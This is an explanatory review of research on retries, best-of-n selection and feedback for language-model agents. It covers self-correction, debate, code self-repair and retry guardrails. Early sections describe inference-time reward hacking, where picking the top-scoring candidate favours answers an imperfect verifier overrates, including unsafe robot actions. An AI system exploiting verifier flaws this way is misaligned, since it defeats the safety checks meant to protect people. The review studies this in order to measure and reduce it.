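A retry loop takes the first proposal that passes. *Best-of-n* draws n proposals and keeps the one with the highest score, which makes it more vulnerable to the checker's mistakes. As n grows, a larger share of the chosen answers can be wrong, because picking the highest score favours proposals that the checker overrates.

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested this on simulated robots. A vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements at each decision. A verifier simulated each sequence, scored it equally on safety and task progress, and passed the highest-scoring one to the robot. In 60 test cases, each run ten times, the robot had to handle objects without breaking rules about how to grasp them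 or touching obstacles or human hands.

The *perfect verifier* used the same simulation that determined what really happened. Each *imperfect verifier* had one of three built-in errors: its expected object positions were typically off by 10 cm along each axis, its simulated arm responded too weakly to commands, or its simulated arm responded too strongly.

| | One candidate | 75, perfect verifier | 75, imperfect verifiers |
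|---|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 43.8% | 49.8% | 47.0% |
| At least one violation | 10.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

Even with a flawed verifier, searching through 75 candidates was therefore still slightly better than taking the first one. But the flaws removed about half of the gain in safe completion and most of the gain in safety. In some groups of tasks, more search made results worse. When the arm responded more strongly in the verifier's simulation than in reality, violations in the hardest human-safety tasks rose from 10% to 18% as the number of candidates grew from 30 to 75. The team picked out such groups after seeing the results, so they illustrate what can happen, not what typically happens.

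Khattar and colleagues distinguish two ways in which the system can choose an unsafe action. In an *accepted unsafe choice*, the verifier predicts the violation, but the system chooses the action anyway because it scores so well on progress. This can happen even with a perfect verifier, and a rule that discards every action with a predicted violation would prevent it. In a *missed unsafe choice*, the verifier fails to predict the violation, so no rule based on its predictions can help.

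Missed unsafe choices became more common as the number of candidates grew. The team took saved decisions from the runs with errors in object positions, discarded all candidates with a predicted violation, and chose the remaining one with the best progress score. Choosing from the first five candidates produced 95 missed unsafe choices, and choosing from all 75 produced 161. Part of this increase may come simply from counting more decisions. The count for five candidates left out 268 decisions in which none of the five looked safe, but the count for 75 included them all. In separate runs with the two arm errors, missed unsafe choices rose from 17 to 50 and from 16 to 42.

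### When more search makes the result worse

An imperfect score doesn't always lead to a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest example, a score that is always too high by the same amount. Such a score still ranks every answer correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring answer does no harm. The outcome depends on whether the score is wrong about the answers it ranks highest. Iyengar shows that, as n grows, the success rate of best-of-n approaches the share of correct answers among those at the very top of the score range.

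Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Suppose a score is reliable except for the top-scoring 5% of answers. The chance that the winner comes from that 5% is 14% with three draws and 92% with 50. Choosing from only a few draws can therefore benefit from the score while mostly avoiding the answers for which it is unreliable.

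They prove that, under certain conditions on the selection method, true quality changes direction at most once as n increases. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. When it rises and then falls, they call the peak the *hacking threshold*. To find it, a team needs some answers with trustworthy scores for comparison.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured such a rise and fall with a small Llama model and a reward model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and dropped to 71.5% with 512 candidates. On harder reasoning problems from BigBench-Hard, it dropped from 17.3% to 1.7%. Their remedy lowers the score of answers that look unlike the model's usual ones, since the reward model is least reliable on such answers. When they combined this penalty with the original score, accuracy on GSM8K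 reached 82.6% and was still 81.1% at 512 candidates. Accuracy on BigBench-Hard still fell, from 18.5% to 11.0%.

Remedies for the robots gave mixed results too. Khattar and colleagues tried choosing at random among the candidates, with higher chances for higher scores, so that one overrated candidate wouldn't always win. At the best settings, this cut violations from 7.8% to 5.2% under one of the arm errors and from 9.5% to 7.2% under the other, but it helped less with errors in object positions. They also refitted the weights of safety and progress. For errors in object positions, this set the safety weight to zero, and violations rose slightly.

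A guardrail that gives yes-or-no verdicts and allows three proposals applies little of this pressure. The risk is greater in systems that generate dozens of candidates and run the one with the best safety score.

### When retries are still worth having

Whether a retry is worthwhile depends on how bad a miss would be. In the example with two kinds of unsafe proposal, each new attempt has a 76% chance of a safe execution and a 5.25% chance of an unsafe one, a ratio of about 14 to one. If stopping has a value of zero, a retry is worthwhile if an unsafe execution is less than about 14 times as bad as a safe completion is good. That may well be the case when tidying up a folder, but not when changing a hospital's patient records.

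If resampling is blind and situations are equally risky, a retry has the same odds as the first attempt, so a system that shouldn't retry shouldn't have made the first attempt either. But when a rejection is a sign of a hard task, as it was for Stroebl and colleagues, the odds get worse with each attempt, so a first attempt can be justified even if a retry isn't.

Retries are most valuable with a strict checker, because they let the agent try again after a false alarm. Suppose a stricter version of the example guardrail catches 50% of the hard-to-see violations instead of 10%, but its false alarm rate is 20% instead of 5%. If the first rejection ends the run, the stricter version lowers safe completion from 76% to 64%. With unlimited retries, it raises safe completion from 93.5% to 95.2% and lowers unsafe completion from 6.5% to 4.8%, though the agent needs about 1.5 proposals per step instead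 of 1.2.

Iyengar found this pattern in real data from a coding agent working on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. With one attempt per bug, the agent fixed 32.5% of them. Adding a language model to filter out bad fixes lowered this to 25.1%, because it rejected some correct fixes and the agent had no second attempt. Iyengar's planning method uses a small test sample to choose the settings. It used no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two and a stricter one for four or more.

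The proof-writing system in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* accepts a proof only if all 16 judgments are favourable. Accepting an invalid proof would end the search, but a wrongly rejected proof usually stays among the candidates for improvement, and the system can still submit it if no proof passes.

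## Have uncounted attempts been mistaken for better agents before?

Uncounted attempts were mistaken for better agents in 2023 and 2024, in research on making language models more capable rather than safer. Many papers proposed ways for a model to debug, criticise or discuss its own work. These methods called the model several times per task, but the systems they were compared with often called it only once. Some studies also used the benchmark's answer key to decide when the model should stop trying, though no answer key is available in real use. When other researchers removed these two advantages, much of the reported improvement disappeared.

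### Elaborate agents against plain retries

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues re-ran three agents that had high published scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. All three run the program the model writes and respond if it fails. LDB debugs the program step by step, Reflexion has the model write down what went wrong before trying again, and LATS searches through alternative solutions.

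The team compared these agents with much simpler baselines. "Retry" gives the model the same prompt up to five times, stopping when a program passes. "Warming" does the same but raises the temperature from 0 to 0.5 over the attempts, so that later ones differ more. "Escalation" starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure, ending with GPT-4. The table gives averages over five runs, with the total cost for all 164 problems.

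| System | Solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| GPT-4 with retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| GPT-4 with warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB (GPT-4) | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS (GPT-4) | 88.0% | $134.50 |

LDB scored 3.7 points higher than a single GPT-4 attempt, but warming gained almost as much, 3.6 points, without any debugging. Warming added $0.52 to the cost, while LDB added $4.43. LATS cost more than 50 times as much as warming and did no better than calling GPT-4 once. Results were similar with older versions of the GPT models, with warming scoring 90.6% and LDB 91.2%.

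Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper that compared its new agent with any of these three baselines on HumanEval. As a result, many people credited planning, reflection and debugging with gains that a few more attempts could produce. The team left open whether these techniques help on harder programming tasks.

The retry baseline ran only the few example tests included in each HumanEval problem description, which are separate from the tests used for scoring. It submitted the first solution that passed the examples, or its last attempt if none did. A user who wrote the same description would have the same examples, so this stopping signal would be available in practice. Some programs from the cheaper models passed the examples but failed the scoring tests, which is why escalation scored below GPT-4 alone.

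Some recent work includes this kind of control from the start. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) examines a strategy in which a coding agent first tries a task with little reasoning and, if it fails, tries again with more. To check whether the benefit came only from having a second attempt, the study also tested trying twice at low effort and twice at high effort. Across five models, stepping up the effort solved more tasks than trying twice at low effort. Trying twice at high effort solved the most but cost substantially more. However, the study counts a task as solved if either attempt passes, and includes the cost of the second only if the first failed. The results therefore assume that the user can reliably tell when the first attempt has failed.

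### Stopping on the correct answer

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) examined self-correction, in which a model answers a question, reviews its answer and then answers again. Researchers had reported large gains on reasoning questions from two well-known methods, RCI and an earlier use of Reflexion. In both cases, they had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising.

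Huang and colleagues ran up to two rounds of self-correction, with and without the answer key. They used school mathematics problems from GSM8K and multiple-choice questions about everyday situations from CommonSenseQA.

| | First answer | Stops when correct | Two rounds, no answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
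| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

A score can only rise when the answer key is used, because the model can't change a correct answer. Without the key, the models often replaced correct answers with wrong ones. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't reliably judge their own reasoning.

Random guessing could account for most of the largest gain in the table. Each CommonSenseQA question has five options, so if GPT-3.5's first answer is wrong, two different random guesses among the other four will include the correct one half the time. Guessing would therefore raise the score from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% that self-correction reached with the answer key.

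Newer models are better at revising their answers. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, without giving them an answer key or any other outside feedback. Revision raised the models' average score on every benchmark. The gains were largest on logic puzzles where the model must find true and false values that satisfy a list of conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5's score on these rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and it never replaced a correct solution with a wrong one. The 2023 finding that self-correction lowers scores therefore no longer holds in general.

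But Stav and colleagues compared revision only with a single attempt, so we can't tell from their results whether revising beats starting afresh. A few lines of code can check a proposed solution to the logic puzzles, so a system could legitimately keep drawing new solutions until one passed. That would be a hard baseline to beat.

One can also calculate from their data how an answer key would have changed a newer model's scores. On multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected a wrong answer on 12.75% of the questions and changed a correct answer to a wrong one on 13.25%, so its score fell by half a percentage point. If an answer key had stopped the model from revising correct answers, the same outputs would have produced a gain of 12.75 points. A guardrail experiment can go wrong in the same way if it uses the benchmark's own record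 of violations to decide which proposals to reject.

### Second chances that have little to do with reasoning

A second attempt can also help because the grading program couldn't read the first answer. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, separated the cases in which both the first and the revised answer were readable from those in which only one was. Where unreadable answers were reasonably common, they affected the scores more than real changes of answer did. In five tests of two very large models, revision raised scores by up to 27.5 points, yet none of the net gain came from questions on which both answers were readable. (These five tests were small.)

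The effect can also make self-correction look harmful. This happened with one set of prompts, where the revised answers tended to run out of space before reaching a conclusion. With repaired prompts, most of the unreadable answers were first attempts, and self-correction looked helpful. To test this explanation, the team forced readable answers from reasoning the models had already written. This removed a median of 71% of the difference between the apparent effect of revision and the effect on readable answers. An agent in a retry loop could benefit in the same way if the only problem with its first tool call was bad formatting.

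The feedback may also contain instructions that the model should have received at the start. Huang and colleagues found an example in a test of Self-Refine, another self-correction method. The test asked a model to write a text using 20 to 30 given words. The original prompt didn't clearly say that the text had to include all of them, but the feedback pointed out the missing ones. In the original study, self-correction raised the share of the words included from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, a single call to GPT-3.5 included 81.8%, and adding self-correction lowered this to 75.1%. A guardrail would gain the same unfair advantage if its rejection messages stated rules that the unguarded agent wasn't given.

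### Debate against voting

In a debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. The majority answer at the end becomes the result. The paper that introduced the method compared three debating copies with a majority vote among three independent answers. But three copies that answer once and then debate for two rounds produce nine answers, so Huang and colleagues also tested a vote among nine independent answers. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 was correct 76.7% of the time with a single answer, 82.5% with a vote among three, 83.0% with the debate and 88.2% with a vote among nine.

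In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) repeated the comparison with 23 newer models that anyone can download. They had three copies of a model debate for three rounds and compared this with a vote among nine independent answers. On average across four sets of questions, a single answer was correct 80.4% of the time, debate 84.4% and voting 84.8%. Voting was clearly ahead on commonsense questions, and the two were about equal on the rest. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens as voting because each copy read the others' answers in every round.

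Groups of identical models debating one another overturned 42.9% of the majorities that were wrong after the first round. But voting without discussion did at least as well, so these corrections don't show that debate is better than extra attempts.

Ferreira and colleagues also found an error that made debate look worse than it was. Some transcripts had grown too long for the models to take in, and the software gave no warning. Fixing this moved debate from 1.8 points behind voting to level with it. Giving both methods the same number of answers therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

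Other recent studies mostly agree. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) compared debate and voting using the same number of tokens for each, and their scores differed by at most 0.7 points at each of six token budgets. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), debate was sometimes worse than a single attempt. Ministral-3-8B, a small model, solved 24.7% of a set of hard mathematics problems in one attempt, 20.7% after debating and 48.3% when it revised its own answers without seeing any others. Most of these experiments used small models. Ferreira and colleagues chose theirs partly because the strongest models make too few mistakes on such questions for debate to correct much.

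### Repairing a program or writing a new one

The closest parallel to a guardrail with corrective feedback is programming, where failed tests give the model information about what went wrong. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, asked whether a model does better by repairing a failed program or by writing a new one. They tested Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on HumanEval and on 300 problems from APPS, a harder set that includes competition problems. The model first wrote one or more drafts. If none passed the tests, it received the error messages, explained each failure and wrote repaired versions.

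The team counted every program, whether draft or repair, and compared the result with the same number of fresh programs. If the model writes d drafts and r repairs of each, the baseline gets

k = d + d × r

independent attempts. Ten drafts with one repair each make 20 programs. With that arrangement, GPT-4's pass rate on APPS was 1.05 times that of 20 fresh programs. Two drafts with ten repairs each make 22 programs, and there the pass rate was only 0.97 times the baseline's. Repair worked best when the model had many different drafts to start from, probably because at least one was then likely to be close to a correct solution.

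Counting programs still favours repair slightly, because the count leaves out the explanations the model also has to write. Olausson and colleagues repeated the analysis with a budget in tokens. The main patterns remained, but repair looked somewhat less useful when the model worked on one program at a time. The budget could also be set in money, and the choice of unit matters for a fair comparison.

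Repair did beat the baseline in some settings, by up to 8% for GPT-4 on APPS and up to 34% for GPT-3.5 on the competition problems, where GPT-3.5's baseline was very low. Better feedback helped much more consistently. When GPT-4 explained the errors in GPT-3.5's programs, the share of successful repairs on APPS rose from 4.7% to 11.5%. In a separate test on 40 of GPT-4's own failed programs, replacing its explanations with human programmers' raised the share from 33.3% to 52.6%. GPT-4's explanations were obviously wrong in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the humans'.

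Both methods used the complete set of tests to determine when to stop, and the same tests were then used to judge whether a program was correct. The comparison between the methods is therefore fair, but the pass rates are higher than a user without complete tests could expect.

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) repeated the comparison on HumanEval with models from 2024 and 2025. The repairing model could make up to four repairs after its first attempt, so both methods had at most five programs per problem.

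| Model | One attempt | Five fresh programs | Up to four repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1% | 79.9% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9% | 90.9% | 93.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6% | 86.0% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.8% | 92.7% | 92.7% |

Repair improved considerably on a single attempt for every model. Generating fresh programs did better than repair for the smallest model, did equally well for Qwen3 and achieved about three quarters of repair's gain for the other two. For Llama 3.3 70B, repair solved four more problems out of 164 than fresh programs did. The error messages may not explain all of the difference, because the methods also used different temperatures (0 for repair and 0.8 for fresh programs).

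Arimbur also reports that repair used fewer tokens than writing fresh programs (112,000 instead of 231,000 for Llama 3.3 70B). This comparison is unfair because repair stopped as soon as a program passed, so the model wrote only 236 programs. The fresh-program method wrote five for every problem, or 820, even when the first was correct. If it had also stopped at the first success, it would probably have used fewer tokens than repair.

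Even with equal attempts and the same stopping rule, a model that repairs its program is given the failed program and a diagnosis of what was wrong with it, while a model that starts over gets neither. Separating the effect of the diagnosis from that of the failed program requires a placebo, a message that shows the failed program but gives no useful diagnosis, as in Verma's experiment.

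## Does feedback help more than simply trying again?

Three experiments published in 2026 gave the comparison condition as many tries as the feedback condition, and their results differ. For small code-writing models, feedback did worse than sampling new answers without it. For a model programming a robot arm, advice after a failure did much better, although the advice didn't have to be about that failure. For agents using websites, whether feedback did better depended on the model and the method.

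### What each control isolates

A diagnosis can contain both general advice about the task and information about the particular failure. To separate their effects, researchers need two more controls besides blind resampling and *placebo feedback*. *Mismatched feedback* is real feedback on a different failure. *Fixed advice* is the same text every time.

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
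|---|---|
| Blind resampling against a single attempt | More draws |
| Placebo feedback (with the failed attempt) against blind resampling | Seeing the failed attempt and knowing that it failed |
| Real feedback against placebo feedback | Everything useful in the message |
| Fixed advice against blind resampling | General advice about the task |
| Real feedback against mismatched feedback or fixed advice | Information about this particular failure |
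| Advice from the start against the same advice after a failure | Whether the advice has to wait for a failure |

None of the three experiments makes all of these comparisons, which is one reason why their conclusions look so different.

### Small models that repeat their own mistakes

Verma used 378 short Python tasks from MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more thorough tests. The main experiment covered three sizes of the model Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, usually written 1.5B, 3B and 7B). Each model tried every task once. If its program failed, it got up to eight retries in each of four conditions:

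- blind resampling
- placebo feedback, which showed the failed program and said only that it was incorrect
- real feedback, which showed the failed program and the test output
- reflection, which added an instruction to explain the failure in words before rewriting the program

The 1.5B model solved 56.6% of the tasks at the first attempt. Blind resampling raised this to 74.9%, while the other three conditions all reached 68.8%. A study that compared feedback only with a single attempt would have reported a gain of 12.2 percentage points. Verma's controls make it possible to split that gain into parts:

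| Model | More draws | Seeing the failed program | Test output | Total gain from feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | +18.3 | −6.1 | 0.0 | +12.2 |
| 3B | +18.0 | −6.9 | +2.6 | +13.7 |
| 7B | +11.1 | −1.8 | +0.8 | +10.1 |

At every model size, trying again without feedback solved more of the initially failed tasks than retrying with feedback. The 1.5B model, for example, initially failed 164 tasks, of which it solved about 69 without feedback and about 46 with it. Seeing the failed program clearly hurt the two smaller models, while seeing the test output made no statistically significant difference at any size.

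Verma attributes this to *anchoring*, meaning that a model that sees its failed program tends to make small edits to it instead of looking for another approach. To measure this, Verma compared the text of consecutive attempts. 33–68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt when the model could see its failed program, compared with 2–14% under blind resampling.

The harm seems to come from the model's own failed program, rather than from a longer prompt distracting a small model. When Verma added two solved programs from other tasks to the prompt, success rates didn't change measurably. The harm also appeared in a version of the 1.5B model without compressed weights, and in two models from another family, DeepSeek-Coder.

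With the 7B model, the four conditions scored nearly the same. Reflection reached 82.8% and blind resampling 82.0%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Reflection also used 2.5 times as many output tokens. Anchoring was about as strong as in the smaller models, but Verma suggests that it did less damage because a better model's failed program is a better starting point.

Across six model configurations, the penalty for seeing the failed program shrank as first-attempt success rose. Part of this is arithmetic, since a better model has fewer failed tasks on which to lose points. As a share of the tasks each model initially failed, the penalty was 14–18% for the four configurations of 3B or less, 11% for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and 7% for Qwen 7B. The penalty seems to shrink even by this measure, but only two models show the decline.

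The experiment covers only short, self-contained functions and models of up to 7B parameters. The retries also stopped as soon as a program passed the tests used for scoring, so blind resampling benefited from a perfect checker.

### When a placebo does harm

İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, ran a similar experiment on 290 harder cases. Each case paired a task with a small model (0.5B to 1.5B parameters), and none of eight earlier programs had passed the basic tests. The model then got four new tries in each of five conditions.

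| What the model saw | Cases solved |
|---|---|
| Only the task (blind resampling) | 26 |
| Failed program and up to six failed tests | 26 |
| Failed tests without the program | 15 |
| Failed program and generic reminders (placebo) | 11 |
| Failed program alone | 8 |

The test results clearly helped more than the placebo here, but only enough to make up for the harm of showing the failed program. The study would have concluded that feedback works if its only control had been the placebo. With only blind resampling as a control, it would have found no benefit and missed the useful information in the test results.

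The difference from Verma's null result may come from the number of failed tests in each message or the choice of harder cases. Chance may also play a part, because the advantage over the placebo reversed in a separate sample of 60 cases. Anchoring on the program cannot explain everything, because showing failed tests alone also did worse than blind resampling.

A placebo is therefore not a neutral baseline for language models. Feedback can beat a placebo because the feedback helps or because the placebo hurts performance, so a study also needs a comparison with blind resampling to tell which.

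### Advice that didn't have to match the failure

Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, tested a model that writes Python programs to control a simulated robot arm. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had to lift a cube or stack one cube on another. The team collected 252 failed programs and allowed up to five retries for each, resetting the scene each time.

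After each failure, a set of rules assigned one of 14 labels, such as a failed grasp or an object released too early. Each label added a short fixed instruction to the next prompt. For example, if the program had tried to lift an object without gripping it, the instruction was to grasp the object first. In most conditions the model then wrote a new program without seeing the old one, which removed the source of anchoring in Verma's experiment.

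| Retry condition | Failures recovered |
|---|---|
| Blind resampling | 68.3% |
| Feedback for the actual failure | 85.3% |
| Feedback for a different failure | 86.1% |
| Fixed advice for the task | 86.1% |
| Programming rules repeated from the prompt | 61.1% |
| Feedback, with the failed program to edit | 21.4% |

Feedback beat blind resampling by 17.1 points, with a 95% interval of 9.9 to 24.2 (roughly, the range of true differences that fit the data). Feedback also used fewer tokens in total, because more runs succeeded early. When Aphale and Singh limited both methods to the same number of tokens per failure, feedback's advantage was 15.9 points at 2,000 tokens and 14.7 at 5,000.

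Yet matching the feedback to the failure that had just happened made no detectable difference. In the mismatched condition, the feedback always came from a failure on the same task but with a different label. Matching the label changed recovery by −0.8 points (interval −6.3 to +4.8), so the experiment can't rule out a benefit of a few points. But most of the gain over resampling evidently came from advice that suited the task in general.

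This may partly reflect the design. A model that starts again without its old program may make a different mistake next time, so a diagnosis of the old mistake is less useful to it than to a model editing that program. The editing condition could have tested this, but its score was so low that it provides little evidence either way. The low score is consistent with anchoring, although Aphale and Singh point out that the instruction to the model also changed in this condition.

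If general advice is what helps, it can be given before any failure. Aphale and Singh tested this on 700 new scenes, with up to six attempts in each.

| | First attempt | Within six attempts | Tokens per solved scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind resampling | 19.3% | 73.1% | 3,623 |
| Feedback after each failure | 19.3% | 89.6% | 2,578 |
| Fixed advice after each failure | 19.3% | 90.1% | 2,564 |
| Fixed advice from the start | 36.9% | 92.4% | 2,087 |

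Giving the advice from the start nearly doubled first-attempt success. The final scores of the three advised versions were too close to separate statistically. The prompt in the last row also contained a longer general instruction and, oddly, a header saying that an earlier attempt had failed. The advice may therefore not account for all of the improvement in first attempts.

The same kind of advice lowered recovery on another task, fitting a nut onto a peg. The instruction for a failed grasp said to grip an object at its centre, but the nut had to be gripped by its rim. Blind resampling recovered 97.5% of 40 failures, while feedback recovered 82.5% and feedback from other failures of that task recovered 62.5%. Advice also has to be short. In an earlier round of the cube experiments, giving the model all the relevant instructions at once lowered recovery by 36 points compared with blind resampling.

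A larger model, with 32B parameters, did no better with feedback than with blind resampling. It lifted the cube in every scene at the first attempt, so there were no failures to retry. On stacking, feedback and blind resampling each recovered the same 52 of 55 failures. These results leave open whether feedback would help this model on tasks that are hard for it.

### Remembering past failures over a whole task

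The third experiment, from *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026), tested three ways for an agent to learn from its failures. It used two sets of tasks that took many steps per attempt. MiniWoB consists of small exercises such as filling in forms, and in WebShop the agent has to find and buy a product that fits a description. The agent had up to six complete attempts at each task and stopped at the first success.

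The first method is Reflexion, which Kapoor and colleagues also tested. The agent rereads all its written reflections before each new attempt. The second, adapted from Dynamic Cheatsheet, keeps rewriting a single page of lessons. The third, adapted from ACE, adds new lessons to a playbook. The control was memory-free retry, which is blind resampling of a whole attempt. The environment resets, and the agent starts again with no text from its earlier failures. All four conditions shared the same first attempt, so they could differ only after it failed.

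The table gives the success rate of memory-free retry within six attempts, then each method's difference from that rate in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Model and tasks | Retry | Reflexion | Cheat sheet | Playbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MiniWoB | 87.3% | +1.6 (−0.6 to +4.1) | −1.6 (−5.5 to +1.7) | +2.0 (+0.2 to +4.4) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, WebShop | 45.0% | +6.0 (0.0 to +12.0) | +1.0 (−6.0 to +8.0) | +14.0 (+7.0 to +22.0) |
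| GPT-5.4 nano, MiniWoB | 82.5% | +3.4 (−0.3 to +8.1) | −0.9 (−3.1 to +1.7) | +2.0 (−0.9 to +5.5) |
| GPT-5.4 nano, WebShop | 39.0% | +16.0 (+8.0 to +25.0) | +6.0 (−2.0 to +14.0) | +11.0 (+2.0 to +20.0) |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX, MiniWoB | 82.5% | −1.3 (−3.3 to +0.8) | −3.3 (−6.3 to −0.3) | +0.2 (−1.7 to +2.2) |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX, WebShop | 50.0% | −4.0 (−12.0 to +4.0) | −11.0 (−19.0 to −3.0) | −5.0 (−13.0 to +3.0) |

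Of the 18 differences, 11 are positive and seven are negative. Four of the positive differences and two of the negative ones have intervals that exclude zero. With this many comparisons, one of the smaller effects could be due to chance, but the gains of 14 and 16 points on WebShop are hard to explain that way. Memory of past failures can help more than another try, but no method did so reliably.

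These comparisons match the number of attempts but not the number of tokens. On WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano used 3.6 times as many tokens with Reflexion as with plain retries, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash used four times as many with the playbook. An equal token budget would have allowed more plain retries, though it isn't clear how much they would have helped. DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed 61 WebShop tasks at the first attempt and completed only six of them with five plain retries.

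Bai and colleagues also varied how often an agent saw its reflections, using GPT-4o mini on two other sets of tasks. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, the agent's final score was 49% when it always saw its reflections and 50% when it never did. On AlfWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-only world, the scores were 76.1% and 74.6%. The highest AlfWorld score, 81.3%, came from showing the reflections before about three quarters of the retries. None of these differences in final scores is statistically clear.

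The totals on AlfWorld were similar, but the agent solved partly different sets of tasks. When it was always shown the reflections, it solved 15 tasks that it failed without them, but failed 13 that it solved without them. Evidently, reflections can help an agent find a working approach but can also make it persist with a mistake.

Bai and colleagues built on this by developing VEX², a method in which a language model lists several possible approaches after each failure and divides the remaining attempts among them. VEX² scored 1.6 to 17 points higher than memory-free retry across all six settings of the main experiment, and four of the six intervals excluded zero.

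### Why the three experiments disagree

Differences in how varied the fresh attempts were explain much of the disagreement. Verma's small models wrote quite different programs when they started again, so blind resampling explored many approaches, whereas seeing a past failure made the models more repetitive. On AlfWorld, agents that didn't see their reflections repeated the exact actions of an earlier failed attempt in 38% of retries, compared with 11% when they did see them. None of the 304 exact repeats succeeded, while about a fifth of the changed attempts did.

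The WebShop results fit the same explanation. Plain retries recovered 10% of first-attempt failures for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 15% for GPT-5.4 nano and 25% for GLM-4.7-FlashX. The playbook raised the overall scores of DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 14 points and GPT-5.4 nano by 11, but lowered that of GLM-4.7-FlashX by 5. Feedback was more helpful for models that recovered fewer failures through plain retries, although three models are too few to establish a pattern.

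The content of the message matters too. Verma's test output included details that small models apparently couldn't use. The robot instructions stated directly what a working program should do. On the nut task, the instruction was wrong and did harm.

### Larger models and more informative feedback

Anchoring also occurs in larger models. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, compared independent answers with chains in which the model sees one or more of its earlier answers. They tested models including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics and programming problems. Independent answers were generally better. Answers in a chain were more alike, and the models spent less time reasoning about each new one. As in Verma's experiment, the length of the prompt wasn't the problem, since adding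 up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code didn't lower the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Better feedback closed the gap for some of these models. The chains first received errors only from the few public tests that come with each programming problem. When Gu and colleagues added errors from the hidden tests, which a real user couldn't provide, the chains caught up with independent answers for Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 14B model, but not for a 7B model.

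Some newer models gain much more from feedback. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave four models five attempts at each of 45 programming tasks from MBPP Pro, under three conditions. In one, the attempts were independent. In the other two, the model saw its earlier programs and was either told only that the last one was rejected or shown up to two failed tests with the expected results.

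| Model | Independent attempts | Bare denial | Failed tests shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 80.7% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.6% | 62.2% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 59.3% | 58.5% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 45.2% | 48.1% | 67.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did 17 points better after even a bare denial than when it started afresh, which is the opposite of what Verma found for small models. Yen and colleagues think Sonnet can work out for itself why its program failed. It also never submitted the same program twice in a row, whereas Qwen3 Coder Flash did so in 48% of its retries on this set of tasks and a similar one. Verma's results for small models are therefore a poor guide to how a stronger model will respond to a denial.

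The last column needs more caution, because the messages reveal part of what the tests check and can make up for an unclear task. Yen and colleagues removed 15 of their original 100 programming tasks because the tests called a function whose name wasn't in the prompt. A model could learn the name from the feedback, but could only guess it when starting afresh. Some of the remaining tasks may have similar but subtler gaps.

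A second experiment in the same study more closely resembles a guardrail that states its rule. Yen and colleagues had five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, answer specialist questions, and graded the answers against a list of requirements. They then measured how many of the requirements missed in the first answer were met in the best later one.

| What the model received | Missed requirements repaired |
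|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier attempts | 36.5% |
| Bare denial | 34.4% |
| Criticism from a model without the list | 36.8% |
| Criticism from a model with the list | 73.8% |

In this study, strong models gained nothing from a bare denial or from uninformed criticism, but they gained a great deal from criticism that drew on requirements hidden from them. Simply trying again is a poor substitute for that kind of information. However, the study never gave the models the requirements at the start, so it can't show whether the criticism helped more than a more complete prompt would have. That comparison changed the conclusion in the robot experiment.

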